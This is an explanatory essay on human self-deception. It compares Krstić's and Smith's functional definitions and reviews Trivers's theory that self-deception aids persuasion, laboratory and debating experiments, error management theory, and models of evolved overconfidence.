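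This ingenious example depends on the psychology being right. If men just liked large dark eyes, as they might like a good haircut, the belladonna misled nobody. But if Krstić is right about the pupils, women kept using belladonna because it worked, and it worked because it misled men, so the practice could have acquired the function of misleading much as a learned habit acquires its function. The example is harder to reconcile with Krstić's view that functions are proximal, since belladonna's first effect is to widen the pupil. He could reply that the women's behaviour was making themselves look aroused, just as "playing dead" describes the snake's behaviour by the impression it gives. But then whether a behaviour has the function of misleading partly depends on how we choose to describe it.

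### Krstić's three conditions

Krstić thinks self-deception typically works the same way, except that the deceiver and the victim are one person. The friend feels anxious when he fails at work. Blaming his boss makes him feel better. He may notice this, but he doesn't notice that it works by giving him a false picture of his own abilities.

On Krstić's definition, a person, S, deceives himself about p in a context C by performing an action φ if and only if:

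1. S performs φ in C because of a desire, an emotion or an interest, or as part of a strategy, which may be nonconscious.
2. The function of φ in C is to mislead. If φ also has some further result, such as satisfying the desire, then it achieves this result better than some other action would.
3. Because φ has this function, it misleads S about p.

Krstić chose the words "about p" so that a self-deceiver need not believe anything false. Suppose the boss did cause the friend's latest failure, but the friend had no evidence of this and would have blamed the boss anyway. The friend's belief is true, but he has still misled himself about the relationship between his boss and his work. Self-deception can also spread from one subject to another. A mother who deceives herself about whether her son smokes pot may start to deceive herself about why she no longer cleans his room, where she might find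 some.

The action need not be directed at the person himself. By blaming the boss, the friend might mislead himself or someone else. Suppose he brags because he wants admiration, his bragging has the function of misleading his colleagues, and he ends up believing his own boasts. He seems to meet all three of Krstić's conditions, but he doesn't meet Smith's unless something in him also has the function of making *his own* tracking component go wrong.

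It isn't obvious which verdict is better. A salesman who comes to believe his own sales talk has misled himself with something that exists to mislead. But he also resembles the man who fired at his own donkey and hit his neighbour's, a case Krstić used to show that accidents aren't deception. Krstić would presumably reply that the sales talk's function is to mislead whoever hears it, just as a snake that plays dead can mislead a harmless passer-by as well as a predator.

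### Othello's jealousy

Under Smith's definition, the friend can be self-deceived only if he has a component that is supposed to be accurate. He might have no such component for judging his own ability, if people's opinions of themselves have only ever served to keep up their spirits. In that case, his high opinion of himself serves its function and no tracking component misrepresents anything. Smith would then have to say that he is not self-deceived, unless the opinion misleads some other component, such as one that predicts whether he will finish a task on time. Krstić avoids this problem because he asks only whether blaming the boss has the function of misleading.

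Krstić objects to Smith's requirement with an example from Shakespeare. Iago deceives Othello by exploiting Othello's uncontrollable jealousy, which in Krstić's view does not have the purpose of representing anything accurately. If deceivers can exploit such traits, it seems that a victim need not have a component that serves to represent things accurately.

Smith can answer this objection. His definition requires that something in Othello have the function of representing the world accurately and that something of Iago's make it go wrong, but Iago may do this by using Othello's jealousy. Othello's belief about his wife goes wrong, and the capacity to form beliefs about what other people are doing surely has accuracy among its functions, even in a man whose jealousy often overpowers it. To refute Smith, Krstić would need a case in which someone is deceived although no such component goes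 wrong, and it is hard to see what Othello would then be deceived about. The friend whose opinion of himself was never supposed to be accurate is a more serious problem for Smith.

### Intended self-deception

Iago's lies are new, so past selection can't have favoured them. But they have an obvious purpose, because he intends them to mislead. Krstić describes a swindler who tries to get his victim's money by lying about a money-making scheme. Misleading the victim is the means to that end, and Krstić takes the means to be the function of the lie.

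He therefore counts both intended and unintended self-deception. Suppose the friend keeps every compliment he receives in a folder and throws away every complaint, hoping to come to think better of himself. If the plan works, he satisfies all three conditions. Smith's theory, which Krstić classifies as non-intentionalist, has more difficulty with this case, because the folder is not a component of the friend's mind and his plan to use it may be the first of its kind. Smith could include the case only if the intention itself counted as something in the friend with the purpose of misleading him.

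Ordinary usage gives Krstić some support. In two experiments, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025, *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*) found that people treat intent as sufficient for self-deception but not necessary. A definition that excludes people who deceive themselves on purpose would therefore be narrower than the everyday concept. But participants treated other features, including motive, the same way. This is awkward for both Smith and Krstić, because if a motive can be enough, people apply the word "self-deception" without asking whether anything has the function of misleading.

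Because Krstić includes intended cases, he must also explain how an intended deception gets its function. He describes a proper function as whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected a thing for. The firefly's flash fits this description, but the swindler's lie may be entirely new, and so have no history of selection. Krstić could say that the lie derives its function from the capacity to form intentions, which presumably has a function of its own and performs it by producing actions suited to particular goals. He could then use one notion of function for both cases, though the lie would get its function less directly than the flash does.

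### The bereaved parents

On Krstić's reading, Smith holds that self-deception brings a benefit, and that this benefit explains why the person deceives herself. Krstić denies that self-deception has to bring a benefit. He describes parents who have deceived themselves into believing they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. The belief doesn't seem to bring them any benefit, real or perceived, and it probably harms them.

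There might be a hidden benefit, perhaps that the parents find guilt easier to bear than the thought that nobody could have done anything. Krstić discussed a theory of this general kind in an earlier article, *On the function of self-deception* (2021), in which people who deceive themselves into unwelcome beliefs accept short-term harm to protect something they see as more important. He argued that the theory was too narrow, and pointed to altruistic self-deception among other cases. It is also easy to think of a hidden benefit for almost any belief, so this defence of Smith is weak without independent evidence about the parents.

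Smith has a better defence, which is that his definition of deception doesn't require a benefit on every occasion, so it can apply to the parents even if they gain nothing. Where the wasps have died out, a mirror orchid's flowers still have the function of deceiving them, although the flowers no longer benefit the plant. Similarly, a distorting component may have spread because it usually helped people, even if it harms these parents.

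He would still have to explain how a mechanism that makes grieving parents blame themselves ever helped anyone. The usefulness of a different mechanism, which makes people blame their bosses, can hardly be enough. But Krstić needs an explanation too. If the parents didn't intend to mislead themselves, their self-blame can have the function of misleading them only if selection once favoured an effect of misleading people in this way, or in some way from which this one derives.

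Krstić considers the objection that selection should have removed harmful self-deception. He replies that evolution may need time, and that a society can tolerate harmful traits or compensate for their effects. He thinks our tendency to overrate ourselves may be an example. This reply explains how a harmful trait could last, but not how it got the function of misleading. If the parents' self-blame never had that function, grief has merely distorted their judgment, and they fail Krstić's own second condition. The parents' case therefore doesn't favour his account over Smith's as clearly as he thinks.

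### How to find the function

To apply either definition, we have to decide what has the function of misleading. It is controversial whether rationalisations do. Krstić regards it as "fairly uncontroversial" that they are designed to mislead, but Mele would explain the friend's excuses by the friend's desires and some ordinary habits of thought. This difficulty may explain why Krstić calls Sid merely mistaken when criticising Mele but self-deceived when applying his own account.

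Krstić admits that other cases are unclear, such as that of a husband who believes his wife loves him, although everything suggests that she was only after his money. He seems just to ignore some unpleasant truths rather than construct elaborate excuses for her, and people may do that as an involuntary response to stress. Or he might be in denial or wilfully ignorant. So it isn't obvious that his behaviour meets the condition of having the function of misleading.

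Krstić replies that defining a phenomenon and giving criteria for identifying it are independent tasks, and that his article attempts only the definition. He refers readers to section 3.2 of his short book for a way to identify the functions of deceptive behaviour. He is right that the tasks are different, since one can define a fever as a raised body temperature without saying how to measure it. But he rejected Mele's account because it counts mistakes as deception, and his own definition can help us separate the two only if we can sometimes tell which behaviours have the function of misleading.

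In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) also holds that self-deceivers must "not be themselves". If this means that they reason in ways they normally would not, we could look for signs of it, such as the husband judging other people's marriages more shrewdly than his own. But that would show only that something interferes when he thinks about his wife. Fear could interfere without anything having the function of misleading him.

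Krstić's second condition provides part of a test, because it compares the action with alternatives. If a walk calmed the boastful friend just as well as blaming his boss, we would have less reason to think that his relief depends on a false belief. If he felt better only while convinced that the boss was at fault, and worse as soon as he doubted it, the false belief would probably be what relieves him.

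Even this would not establish a function, because a belief can comfort someone without existing for that reason. Smith would also need evidence that something in the friend is supposed to judge his work accurately, even if it has never done so. Both philosophers would need to know whether the friend makes such excuses because misleading him, or people like him, was beneficial in the past. That depends on how he acquired the habit, or on what the tendency did for his ancestors.

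## Self-deception as a help in deceiving others

Self-deception often leads people to make bad decisions, but in 1976 the American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that selection could favour it because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own false claims gives fewer signs that they are false.

Trivers suggested in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that if animals often deceive one another, selection should favour those that spot deception. This should in turn favour some self-deception, because a deceiver unaware of his own motives can't reveal them through small signs of awareness. He later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), which argued that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid giving the cues that expose conscious lies.

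If they are right, self-deception has the kind of history that both David Livingstone Smith's and Krstić's definitions require. Misleading the self-deceiver would be how the trait produced its benefit, rather than a side effect.

### From lying to believing

Suppose the boastful friend wants a promotion. He knows he is bad at his job, but tells his manager that he is excellent. If she believes him, he gets promoted and she ends up with a poor team leader. Losses like hers should favour people who are good at spotting lies. But a suspicious listener spends time checking and sometimes turns away people who are telling the truth.

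Lying also becomes harder once listeners are alert, because the liar's behavior can reveal the lie. The friend may fear getting caught, and the effort of hiding his fear can make him look stiff. He also has to keep two versions of his career in mind, the real one and the one he claims, which may slow his answers.

Someone who wrongly believes he is excellent seems sincere when he says so because he is sincere, with nothing to fear or hide and only one version to remember. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people may punish him less if the truth comes out, presumably because we forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie, though he may still lose his reputation for good judgment. They also think that unwarranted confidence brings social advantages even when there is no particular lie to tell.

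Someone who deceives himself also makes his own decisions on bad information. He may accept work he can't do, or ignore advice that would have helped him. Trivers knew that the harm could be serious. He and Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, wrote about the part self-deception played in the 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90. The crew went ahead with a take-off in snow although the co-pilot had said that something looked wrong.

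A small calculation brings these costs and benefits together. Let G be what the friend gains if the manager believes him. If he lies knowingly, she catches him with probability d₁, he then suffers a penalty L₁, and the strain of lying costs him k. If he has deceived himself, she finds him out with probability d₂, the penalty is L₂, and his own misjudgments cost him c. On average he gets

- (1 − d₁)G − d₁L₁ − k from lying knowingly
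- (1 − d₂)G − d₂L₂ − c from deceiving himself

Suppose G = 10, L₁ = 20, L₂ = 10, k = 1 and c = 4. If the manager catches 40 per cent of knowing liars but only 20 per cent of self-deceivers, lying yields −3 and self-deception yields 2. Honesty yields 0, since it brings neither promotion nor penalty, so self-deception is the best of the three. If she catches only 10 per cent of liars and 5 per cent of self-deceivers, lying yields 6 and self-deception 5, so lying is better. The theory therefore works only if listeners are fairly good at catching liars, unless self-deception saves a good deal of strain or punishment.

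### Does the mind keep a record of the truth?

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) admires the theory but objects when psychologists extend it to cases without an audience. They often say, for example, that people are too optimistic because optimism motivates them. Pinker imagines a person who passes up a venture worth trying at its 35 per cent chance of success, because he acts only when he thinks his chance is above 50 per cent. Evolution could get him to act by raising his estimate to 70 per cent, but it could also leave his estimate alone and lower his threshold to 30 per cent.

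Pinker thinks the second design is better because other decisions may depend on the same estimate. A man who always dresses too warmly should change his rule about sweaters rather than set his thermometer to read five degrees too high. The altered thermometer would read 35°F when the temperature was 30°F, and he would leave his potted plants out to die in the frost.

An audience can give the friend a reason to bias his estimate of his own ability. He could keep the estimate accurate and change only his rule about what to say, but then he would be lying, and lying would give him away. Biasing the estimate itself makes sense only if other people can somehow detect what he believes.

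Pinker's other objection is that self-deception requires more than inaccuracy. An inaccurate thermostat, for example, doesn't deceive itself. He thinks a self-deceiving mind must have two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate, and the part with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. Trivers's theory explains why anyone would have such an odd arrangement. The inflated self-image is there to impress other people, and the accurate one keeps the person from losing touch with reality.

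Many supposed cases of self-deception fail this test, or at least haven't been shown to pass it. For example, Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch found that people tend to mistake a flattering version of their own face for the real one. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that their brains also hold a more accurate picture, or that anything suppresses it.

Von Hippel and Trivers agree that the mind can divide in this way. They suggest that people's conscious memories or attitudes may differ from their unconscious ones, and that automatic processes may register what controlled ones miss. But they deny that a self-deceived mind must always hold the truth somewhere, because people can also deceive themselves by never taking it in.

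They cite a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez. Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. They told some students that a change of colour would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. So an unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Students who seemed to be getting bad news took longer to accept the result than the others did, and were more likely to repeat the test.

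Someone who stops looking when the news is good never receives the bad news, so he has no accurate representation to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers think he must still have some awareness that unwelcome information could be coming, or he would have no reason to stop when he does. That awareness falls well short of Pinker's second representation, since a person can know that further evidence might change his mind without knowing what it would show. The students may not even have been unreasonable, since a young person who feels well has some reason to doubt a strip of paper that says he is ill.

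Pinker's requirement is also stronger than the two functional definitions, neither of which requires an accurate record. So a student who stops looking too soon could be self-deceived on either definition, provided that stopping has the function of misleading him. Pinker's test may still help us find such a function, because an accurate record kept alongside a false belief would be a strong sign that the belief was more than a mistake.

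### Persuasion in the laboratory

For decades the theory had little direct evidence. According to *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, a post about one of the later experiments, von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged as late as 2011 that nobody had tested its central prediction. Researchers had found that overconfident people often do well socially. One team followed 894 high-school boys over two school years and found that those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. But these boys may also have been more outgoing or better looking, which could explain their popularity. Other experimenters had shown that people exaggerate their abilities in public when doing so benefits them, but this could be bluffing rather than self-deception.

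Megan Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied how people gather information before they persuade. They asked about 300 people online to write a persuasive piece about a man called Mark, with a bonus for convincing readers. Some had to make him seem likeable, some unlikeable, and the rest could give whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, they all watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they wanted. Some people's early videos mostly showed him behaving well, and others' mostly showed him behaving badly.

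People who had to write in praise of Mark stopped watching videos about him sooner if they saw his good behaviour first. They also came to like him more, and readers found their writing more convincing. This resembles the saliva test, except that the good news was whatever suited the writer's task. But writers who stop once they have enough material may only be saving time, and their good opinion of Mark may simply come from the videos they saw. The researchers also didn't assign people their opinions of Mark, so it is hard to be sure that those opinions made the writing more persuasive.

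In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) addressed both problems with a laboratory experiment in Munich. Their 288 participants, competing in groups of four, had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The experimenters then told half of them, the contestants, that they could each earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later be the interviewers, did not yet know about the interviews.

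Everyone then privately estimated his chance of being in the top two, under a scheme that penalised exaggeration. Each participant named the probability of winning at which he would be equally happy to enter a lottery for 3 euros or to bet on his own result for the same prize. The experimenters then drew the lottery's odds at random. If the odds were better than the number he had named, he entered the lottery. Otherwise, he bet on his result. Someone who thought his chance was 50 per cent but said 70 could therefore miss out on a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of winning.

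The contestants were significantly more confident than the others. They had been chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be better at the puzzles, and their estimates were private, so they had nothing to gain by bluffing. (In an earlier pilot with 32 people, contestants put their chances at 65 per cent on average and the others put theirs at 54, but with so few people the gap could easily have been luck.) A follow-up experiment found a larger effect among people who thought that confidence would help them in the interview. It found no sign that contestants were thinking wishfully, trying to feel less guilty about lying, or keeping their story consistent for the experimenters.

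To find out whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They showed each participant a ball from one of two virtual urns. Participants in the top two saw a ball from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and the others saw a ball from an urn with 5 black and 15 red. A black ball was therefore evidence, but not proof, of being in the top two. Someone who had put his chance of being in the top two at 60 per cent should raise it to about 82 per cent after a black ball and lower it to about 33 per cent after a red one. Among people who had done equally well, luck alone decided who saw which colour.

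Interviewers rated more confident contestants higher. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how confident the contestants said they were, so bearing or tone of voice probably mattered as well as words. The experiment, which Schwardmann and van der Weele published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, is probably the best evidence for the theory. Its first half shows that the prospect of persuading others raises confidence. Its second half shows that confidence persuades when it comes from drawing a black ball, but a contestant who trusts the ball is responding sensibly to evidence. The experiment doesn't show that confidence persuades just as well when it comes from self-deception, though that is a natural assumption.

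Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, tried to connect the two. They gave 600 Americans an online test of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their scores for a reward that depended on accuracy. The other half did these two tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Another 3,000 people reviewed the essays.

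Participants who wrote the essay before estimating their scores gave estimates 0.65 questions higher than those who estimated first, although the two groups had done about equally well. They also thought they had beaten 73 per cent of the other participants, compared with 70 per cent for those who estimated first. Both differences are small but statistically significant. On average, participants slightly underestimated how many questions they had got right, so part of the first increase may have brought their estimates closer to the truth. But they greatly overestimated how they compared with others, and writing the essay first increased that error.

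Another difficulty is that these people gave their estimates after writing in praise of their own performance, and they may have come to believe the praise as they wrote it. Under Trivers's theory, we would expect the false belief to come before the attempt to persuade, as it did in Munich.

Soldà and colleagues also let some participants choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had been right on 80 per cent of the questions they chose, compared with 67 per cent for those about to estimate their scores. When the experimenters chose the questions, there was no significant difference. Soldà and colleagues conclude that people who expect to persuade others look for good news.

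The difference between the groups may come more from careful checking by the people paid for accuracy than from self-deception by the future essay writers. Across the whole study, people got between 75 and 80 per cent of the questions right. If those who chose their own feedback were typical, the future essay writers picked a nearly fair sample of questions, while the people paid for accuracy picked unusually hard ones, presumably to check the answers they doubted.

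The evidence on persuasion was weaker still. Reviewers guessed scores about half a point higher for people who had written their essays first, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the writers' actual scores. Being free to choose feedback did not clearly increase the effect on confidence. A laboratory version with 100 Australian students found larger differences in confidence (1.72 questions and 6.76 percentage points), but with so few people neither was statistically significant. After further analysis, Soldà and colleagues concluded that greater confidence did make people more persuasive, but in the version they published in 2020 they call the evidence only suggestive.

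Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied the question outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), using international debating competitions where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to favour factual beliefs that suited their side, and grew more confident that their side had the stronger case. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and despite a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers.

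The larger payment bears on Pinker's question. If the debaters had access to an accurate estimate, they should have given it when offered more money. They didn't, so either they had no such estimate or they couldn't access it. But debaters who have just prepared one side of a case also have that side's arguments fresh in mind, and people tend to rely on what comes easily to mind even when they have no one to deceive.

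### How good are people at spotting lies?

In the original theory, self-deception is useful because other people catch liars, but people seem to be bad at catching them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If our ancestors were no better, a knowing liar had little reason to fear being caught, and he could lie without the disadvantages of fooling himself.

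Von Hippel and Trivers reply that such experiments make detection unnaturally hard. Participants usually judge strangers who are telling unimportant lies, without being able to question them. Our ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, and the liar often had a lot to lose. This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite an experiment by Michèle Belot and Jeroen van de Ven in which buyers met sellers face to face and spotted the dishonest ones more often than chance. However, a richer setting made little difference, though it should have helped if von Hippel and Trivers are right.

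People detect lies badly in laboratory experiments, but liars' self-deception can't explain this, since the liars in those experiments generally lie on instruction and know they are lying.

A defender of the theory could instead give up the claim about lie detection and rely on the benefits of confidence. The interviewers in Munich may have preferred confident contestants without suspecting anyone of lying. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues have shown mathematically that once a person's beliefs can influence how others see him, there is no general reason to expect evolution to make those beliefs accurate. But Pinker's objection still applies, because if the friend could feign confidence perfectly, he would do better to feign it and keep an accurate view of himself. This version therefore works only if confidence is hard to fake, even if lies are easy to tell, and the Munich experiment did not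 test whether contestants could fake it. Confidence also does not always help. In one experiment that Schwardmann and van der Weele describe, men lowered their stated confidence to seem more likeable when others could see how overconfident they were.

Another objection is that a self-deceiver is worse at protecting his story than a liar who remembers the truth and so knows which subjects to avoid. The friend, once he believes he is excellent, might suggest that the manager telephone his last boss. Trivers's side can answer that a liar has to remember what he told to whom, while a believer has only one story to tell. That makes the believer less likely to contradict himself, but it doesn't stop the manager from learning the truth from the last boss.

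A self-deceiver might avoid this danger if he lost access to the truth only while he was persuading someone. The friend could then impress the manager sincerely and recognize his limits in time to turn down work he couldn't do. His misjudgments would also do less harm. But his mind would have to store the truth and make it available again at the right moment, which requires the double representation that von Hippel and Trivers said was not always necessary.

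The philosopher Eric Funkhouser considers a similar possibility in *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?* (2017). A non-cooperative strategy is one that benefits a person at others' expense, as the friend's boasting does. Funkhouser takes Trivers's account seriously but thinks it covers only some cases. He asks when it would be best to believe a falsehood completely, and when it would be better to be conflicted about it and keep some hold on the truth. The answer depends on how the belief affects both the person who holds it and everyone else. Self-deception doesn't always come at someone's expense. For example, a couple who overrate each other may both be happier for it.

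The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence helps people in the long run, because it may backfire. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that he also thinks "the whole concept is misleading", since no part of us deliberately fools another part. Von Hippel and Trivers could accept this second objection and still keep their causal explanation, which needs only a mechanism that skews belief. The first objection is more serious, because all of these experiments ended within hours or days, before anyone had to live with the consequences of being believed.

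### Present benefits and past selection

The Munich experiment gives good evidence that confidence can persuade, and fairly good evidence that people become more confident when they have someone to persuade. The second finding matters more for the question of function. Constant overconfidence could have many causes, but if overconfidence increases when it would be useful, it seems more likely to exist because it is useful.

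People may still learn to deceive themselves in this way. Von Hippel himself advises people whose careers depend on persuasion to convince themselves first. People who noticed that they did better in interviews when they felt sure of themselves could pick up the habit without inheriting any special disposition to it. That would also explain why the effect in Munich was larger among those who thought confidence would help. On Garson's theory, the habit could have the function of misleading the person who has it, if he kept it because misleading himself had worked. But the habit would have acquired this function within one lifetime, whereas Trivers's claim was about natural selection.

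To support that claim, researchers would need evidence that people differed in an inherited tendency to deceive themselves, and that those with more of it left more descendants because they persuaded others better. Studies of a few hundred students and online workers can't provide this, but they could help test a more specific prediction. If selection shaped self-deception to defeat lie detection, people should deceive themselves more before a shrewd audience than before a gullible one. Some psychologists have looked for this by comparing people who have to deceive someone of higher status with those who have to deceive an equal. A clear difference would fit Trivers's theory better than it would fit a general habit of talking oneself up, although people could also have learned to deceive themselves more before some audiences than others.

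## Other possible benefits, and the case against selection

Trivers's theory applies only when there is someone else to deceive. In 2000 he considered what an animal living alone could gain by misrepresenting reality to itself, and he thought the prospects "difficult, if not hopeless". But other theorists think false beliefs could have helped our ancestors avoid danger, win contested resources, keep trying or stay healthy, even when there was nobody to deceive.

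Smith and Krstić can use one of these proposals only if misleading the person produced the benefit and the false belief wasn't just a side effect.

### Snakes and sticks

A walker sees something long and thin in the grass. Running from a stick is a false alarm that wastes a little energy, while ignoring a snake is a miss, and he may die. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, and let p be the probability that the thing is a snake. The average harm is 9p if he stays and 1 − p if he runs. He should therefore run whenever 9p is greater than 1 − p, or p is greater than 0.1, even though most of the things he runs from may well be sticks.

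Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this reasoning to evolution under the name of error management theory. Where one kind of error regularly cost our ancestors more than the other, they argue, selection should have favoured a bias towards the cheaper error. Their rule says how strongly the evidence must point to a state of the world, s, before it is best to adopt the belief that s:

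P(evidence | s) / P(evidence | not s) > [P(not s) / P(s)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. An animal should then treat an object as a snake even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look that way. The rule can also require stronger evidence. In another of their examples, a woman is judging whether a man would stay and help raise a child. She loses 5 units if she wrongly doubts him and 30 if she wrongly trusts him, and 60 per cent of men would stay. She should believe he would stay only if the evidence she sees is more than four times as likely with a man who would stay as with one who would leave.

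An animal that runs at the threshold in the snake example, when the chance of a snake is only about 2 per cent, doesn't seem to believe that there is a snake. Haselton and Nettle say it does, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Two walkers illustrate an important difference that this definition doesn't capture. For both, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first estimates the danger accurately and runs when his estimate is above 10 per cent. The second runs only when his estimate is above 50 per cent, but his mind multiplies the odds of a snake by nine.

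| Real chance of a snake | First walker's estimate | Second walker's estimate | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 32% | Stay |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | Run |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | Run |

The two walkers run from exactly the same things, so nobody could tell from watching them which one has the distorted belief. Only the second is misled, because he overestimates the odds of a snake. Whatever inflates his estimate might have the function of misleading him, since the inflated estimate is what gets him away from snakes. Nothing inflates the first walker's estimate, so nothing in him could have that function.

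We could tell them apart by changing the stakes. If the real chance of a snake is 20 per cent and we offer each man an even bet that the thing is a stick, the first will accept and the second will refuse.

Some biases do seem to affect the estimate itself. The psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers on cables and found that people judged sounds growing louder to be closer than equally distant sounds growing quieter. Being ready too early for an approaching object is safer than being ready too late. If one part of our hearing serves to track distance and another exists to skew the result, Smith's definition may count these listeners as self-deceived, though hardly anyone would call them that. Krstić's definition probably excludes them, since they aren't acting on a desire or an emotion.

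McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory adds something new only when it attributes the safe behaviour to false beliefs. Such beliefs would have been an advantage only if something limited our ancestors' capacity for accurate ones. Otherwise accurate beliefs and well-chosen thresholds for acting would have served them at least as well. Fox (2024) proposes that people also evolved an ability to bias their own beliefs, using experience and what others have taught them. A woman might come to doubt a man's honesty this way. Such an ability would be close to a mechanism whose function is to skew belief, but someone would still have to explain why selection didn't make her more careful instead.

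### Which false beliefs could evolution have favoured?

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for false beliefs that selection had favoured. To qualify, a belief had to come from a mind that was working normally. It had to be a real belief rather than just a cautious way of acting, and the belief itself had to be beneficial, not just the system that produced it.

Most delusions come from damage, so they don't count as biases selected for their effects. For example, a few patients with dementia believe that their own reflection is a stranger who follows them around. One fault, perhaps in recognising faces, gives them a strange experience, and a second stops them from rejecting an absurd explanation of it.

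McKay and Dennett consider whether some breakdowns in how people form beliefs could be useful. A boat's engine may have a shear pin, which snaps when the propeller hits a log and so saves more expensive parts. Similarly, perhaps something in the mind that normally keeps wishes from shaping beliefs gives way under extreme stress. They describe a musician, left quadriplegic by a car crash, who insisted that his former partner was still faithful although she had cut off contact and begun another relationship. The delusion may have saved him from despair. But he also had severe head injuries, which could have caused the delusion without any such mechanism, and a belief that makes someone happier doesn't necessarily lead him to have more descendants.

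Error management also fails McKay and Dennett's test, because careful behaviour doesn't require a false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that nothing is coming. A visitor may tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon while knowing that she is safe. McKay and Dennett call this automatic, belief-like reaction an "alief", a term they take from the philosopher Tamar Gendler.

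The same doubt applies to the idea that fear of watchful gods evolved because it stopped people from cheating and getting caught. In one experiment, students who heard that someone had recently seen a ghost in the testing room were less willing to cheat on a computer task. But the experimenters didn't find out which students believed in ghosts, so some may have felt watched without believing that they were. McKay and Dennett also set Trivers's theory aside, because in 2009 they knew of no direct evidence for it.

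Placebos fail as an example of selected self-deception for a different reason. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the body holds back its resource-intensive defences against illness until help seems to be at hand. In the past, the signs of help were usually genuine. A sugar pill triggers this system much as saccharin triggers a taste for sugar, so the false belief is a by-product and was not itself selected.

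Positive illusions, such as an inflated opinion of oneself or too much optimism about the future, may also have benefits. McKay and Dennett cite research in which 95 per cent of people rated their partners above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth, and suggest that illusions like this could keep couples together while their children are young. They also cite a study of men who had been living with an AIDS diagnosis for about a year in the late 1980s, when there was little hope of survival. Those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months sooner than those who least accepted it. The link remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health.

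The men may still have sensed a decline that those measures missed, in which case failing health caused their acceptance. Even if optimism prolonged their lives, selection would have favoured it only if similar optimism had helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Positive illusions are the best of these candidates, as McKay and Dennett say, but there is little evidence that selection favoured them.

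McKay and Dennett also accept Millikan's remark that "falseness itself could not be the point". They therefore expect to find only tendencies to form certain beliefs without good grounds, not mechanisms that specialise in falsehood. This fits Krstić's account, in which a self-deceiver's belief can be true, better than Smith's, in which the distorting component's function must be to misrepresent. Smith could say instead that the component's function is to raise opinions above what the evidence supports.

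McKay and Dennett raise another problem for Smith, although they don't mention him. People who put on glasses that turn the world upside down stumble at first, but adjust within days. Similarly, if part of the boastful friend's mind always exaggerated his ability by a fifth, the rest of his mind might learn to correct for it. The exaggeration can keep misleading him only if the rest of his mind can't check it. That is more likely with vague qualities than with plain facts, and people do tend to overrate themselves on qualities that are desirable and hard to measure.

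### Overconfidence without an audience

The political scientists Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model, which they published in its final form in 2011, where overconfidence pays although nobody else can detect it. Two individuals meet over a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he takes it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one gets the resource. An individual's expected payoff is

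E = p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

where p_W is his chance of winning a fight, p_L his chance of losing one, and p_O his chance of getting the resource unopposed. Each individual claims the resource if he thinks he is the stronger. In the simplest version, he misjudges his rival's strength by a fixed amount, ε, and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. He may also add a constant, k, to his own strength. He is overconfident if k is above zero and underconfident if it is below.

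Suppose a man of strength 6 and a man of strength 5 want the same resource, and each misjudges the other's strength by 2 in either direction. The stronger man sees his rival as a 3 or a 7, so half the time he gives up a resource he would have won. If he also overrates himself by 2, he thinks he is an 8 and always claims it. But the same bias will sometimes lead a man of strength 5 to fight a man of strength 8, because he takes himself for a 7 and his rival for a 6. Whether the bias helps depends on how valuable the resource is compared with the harm from a fight.

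When r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates himself by ε. When r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if ε is small enough. When r is less than a third of c, a wholly underconfident population is stable. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the misjudgments varied in size. Overconfidence prevailed whenever r was more than about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence prevailed below that. Accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at the threshold.

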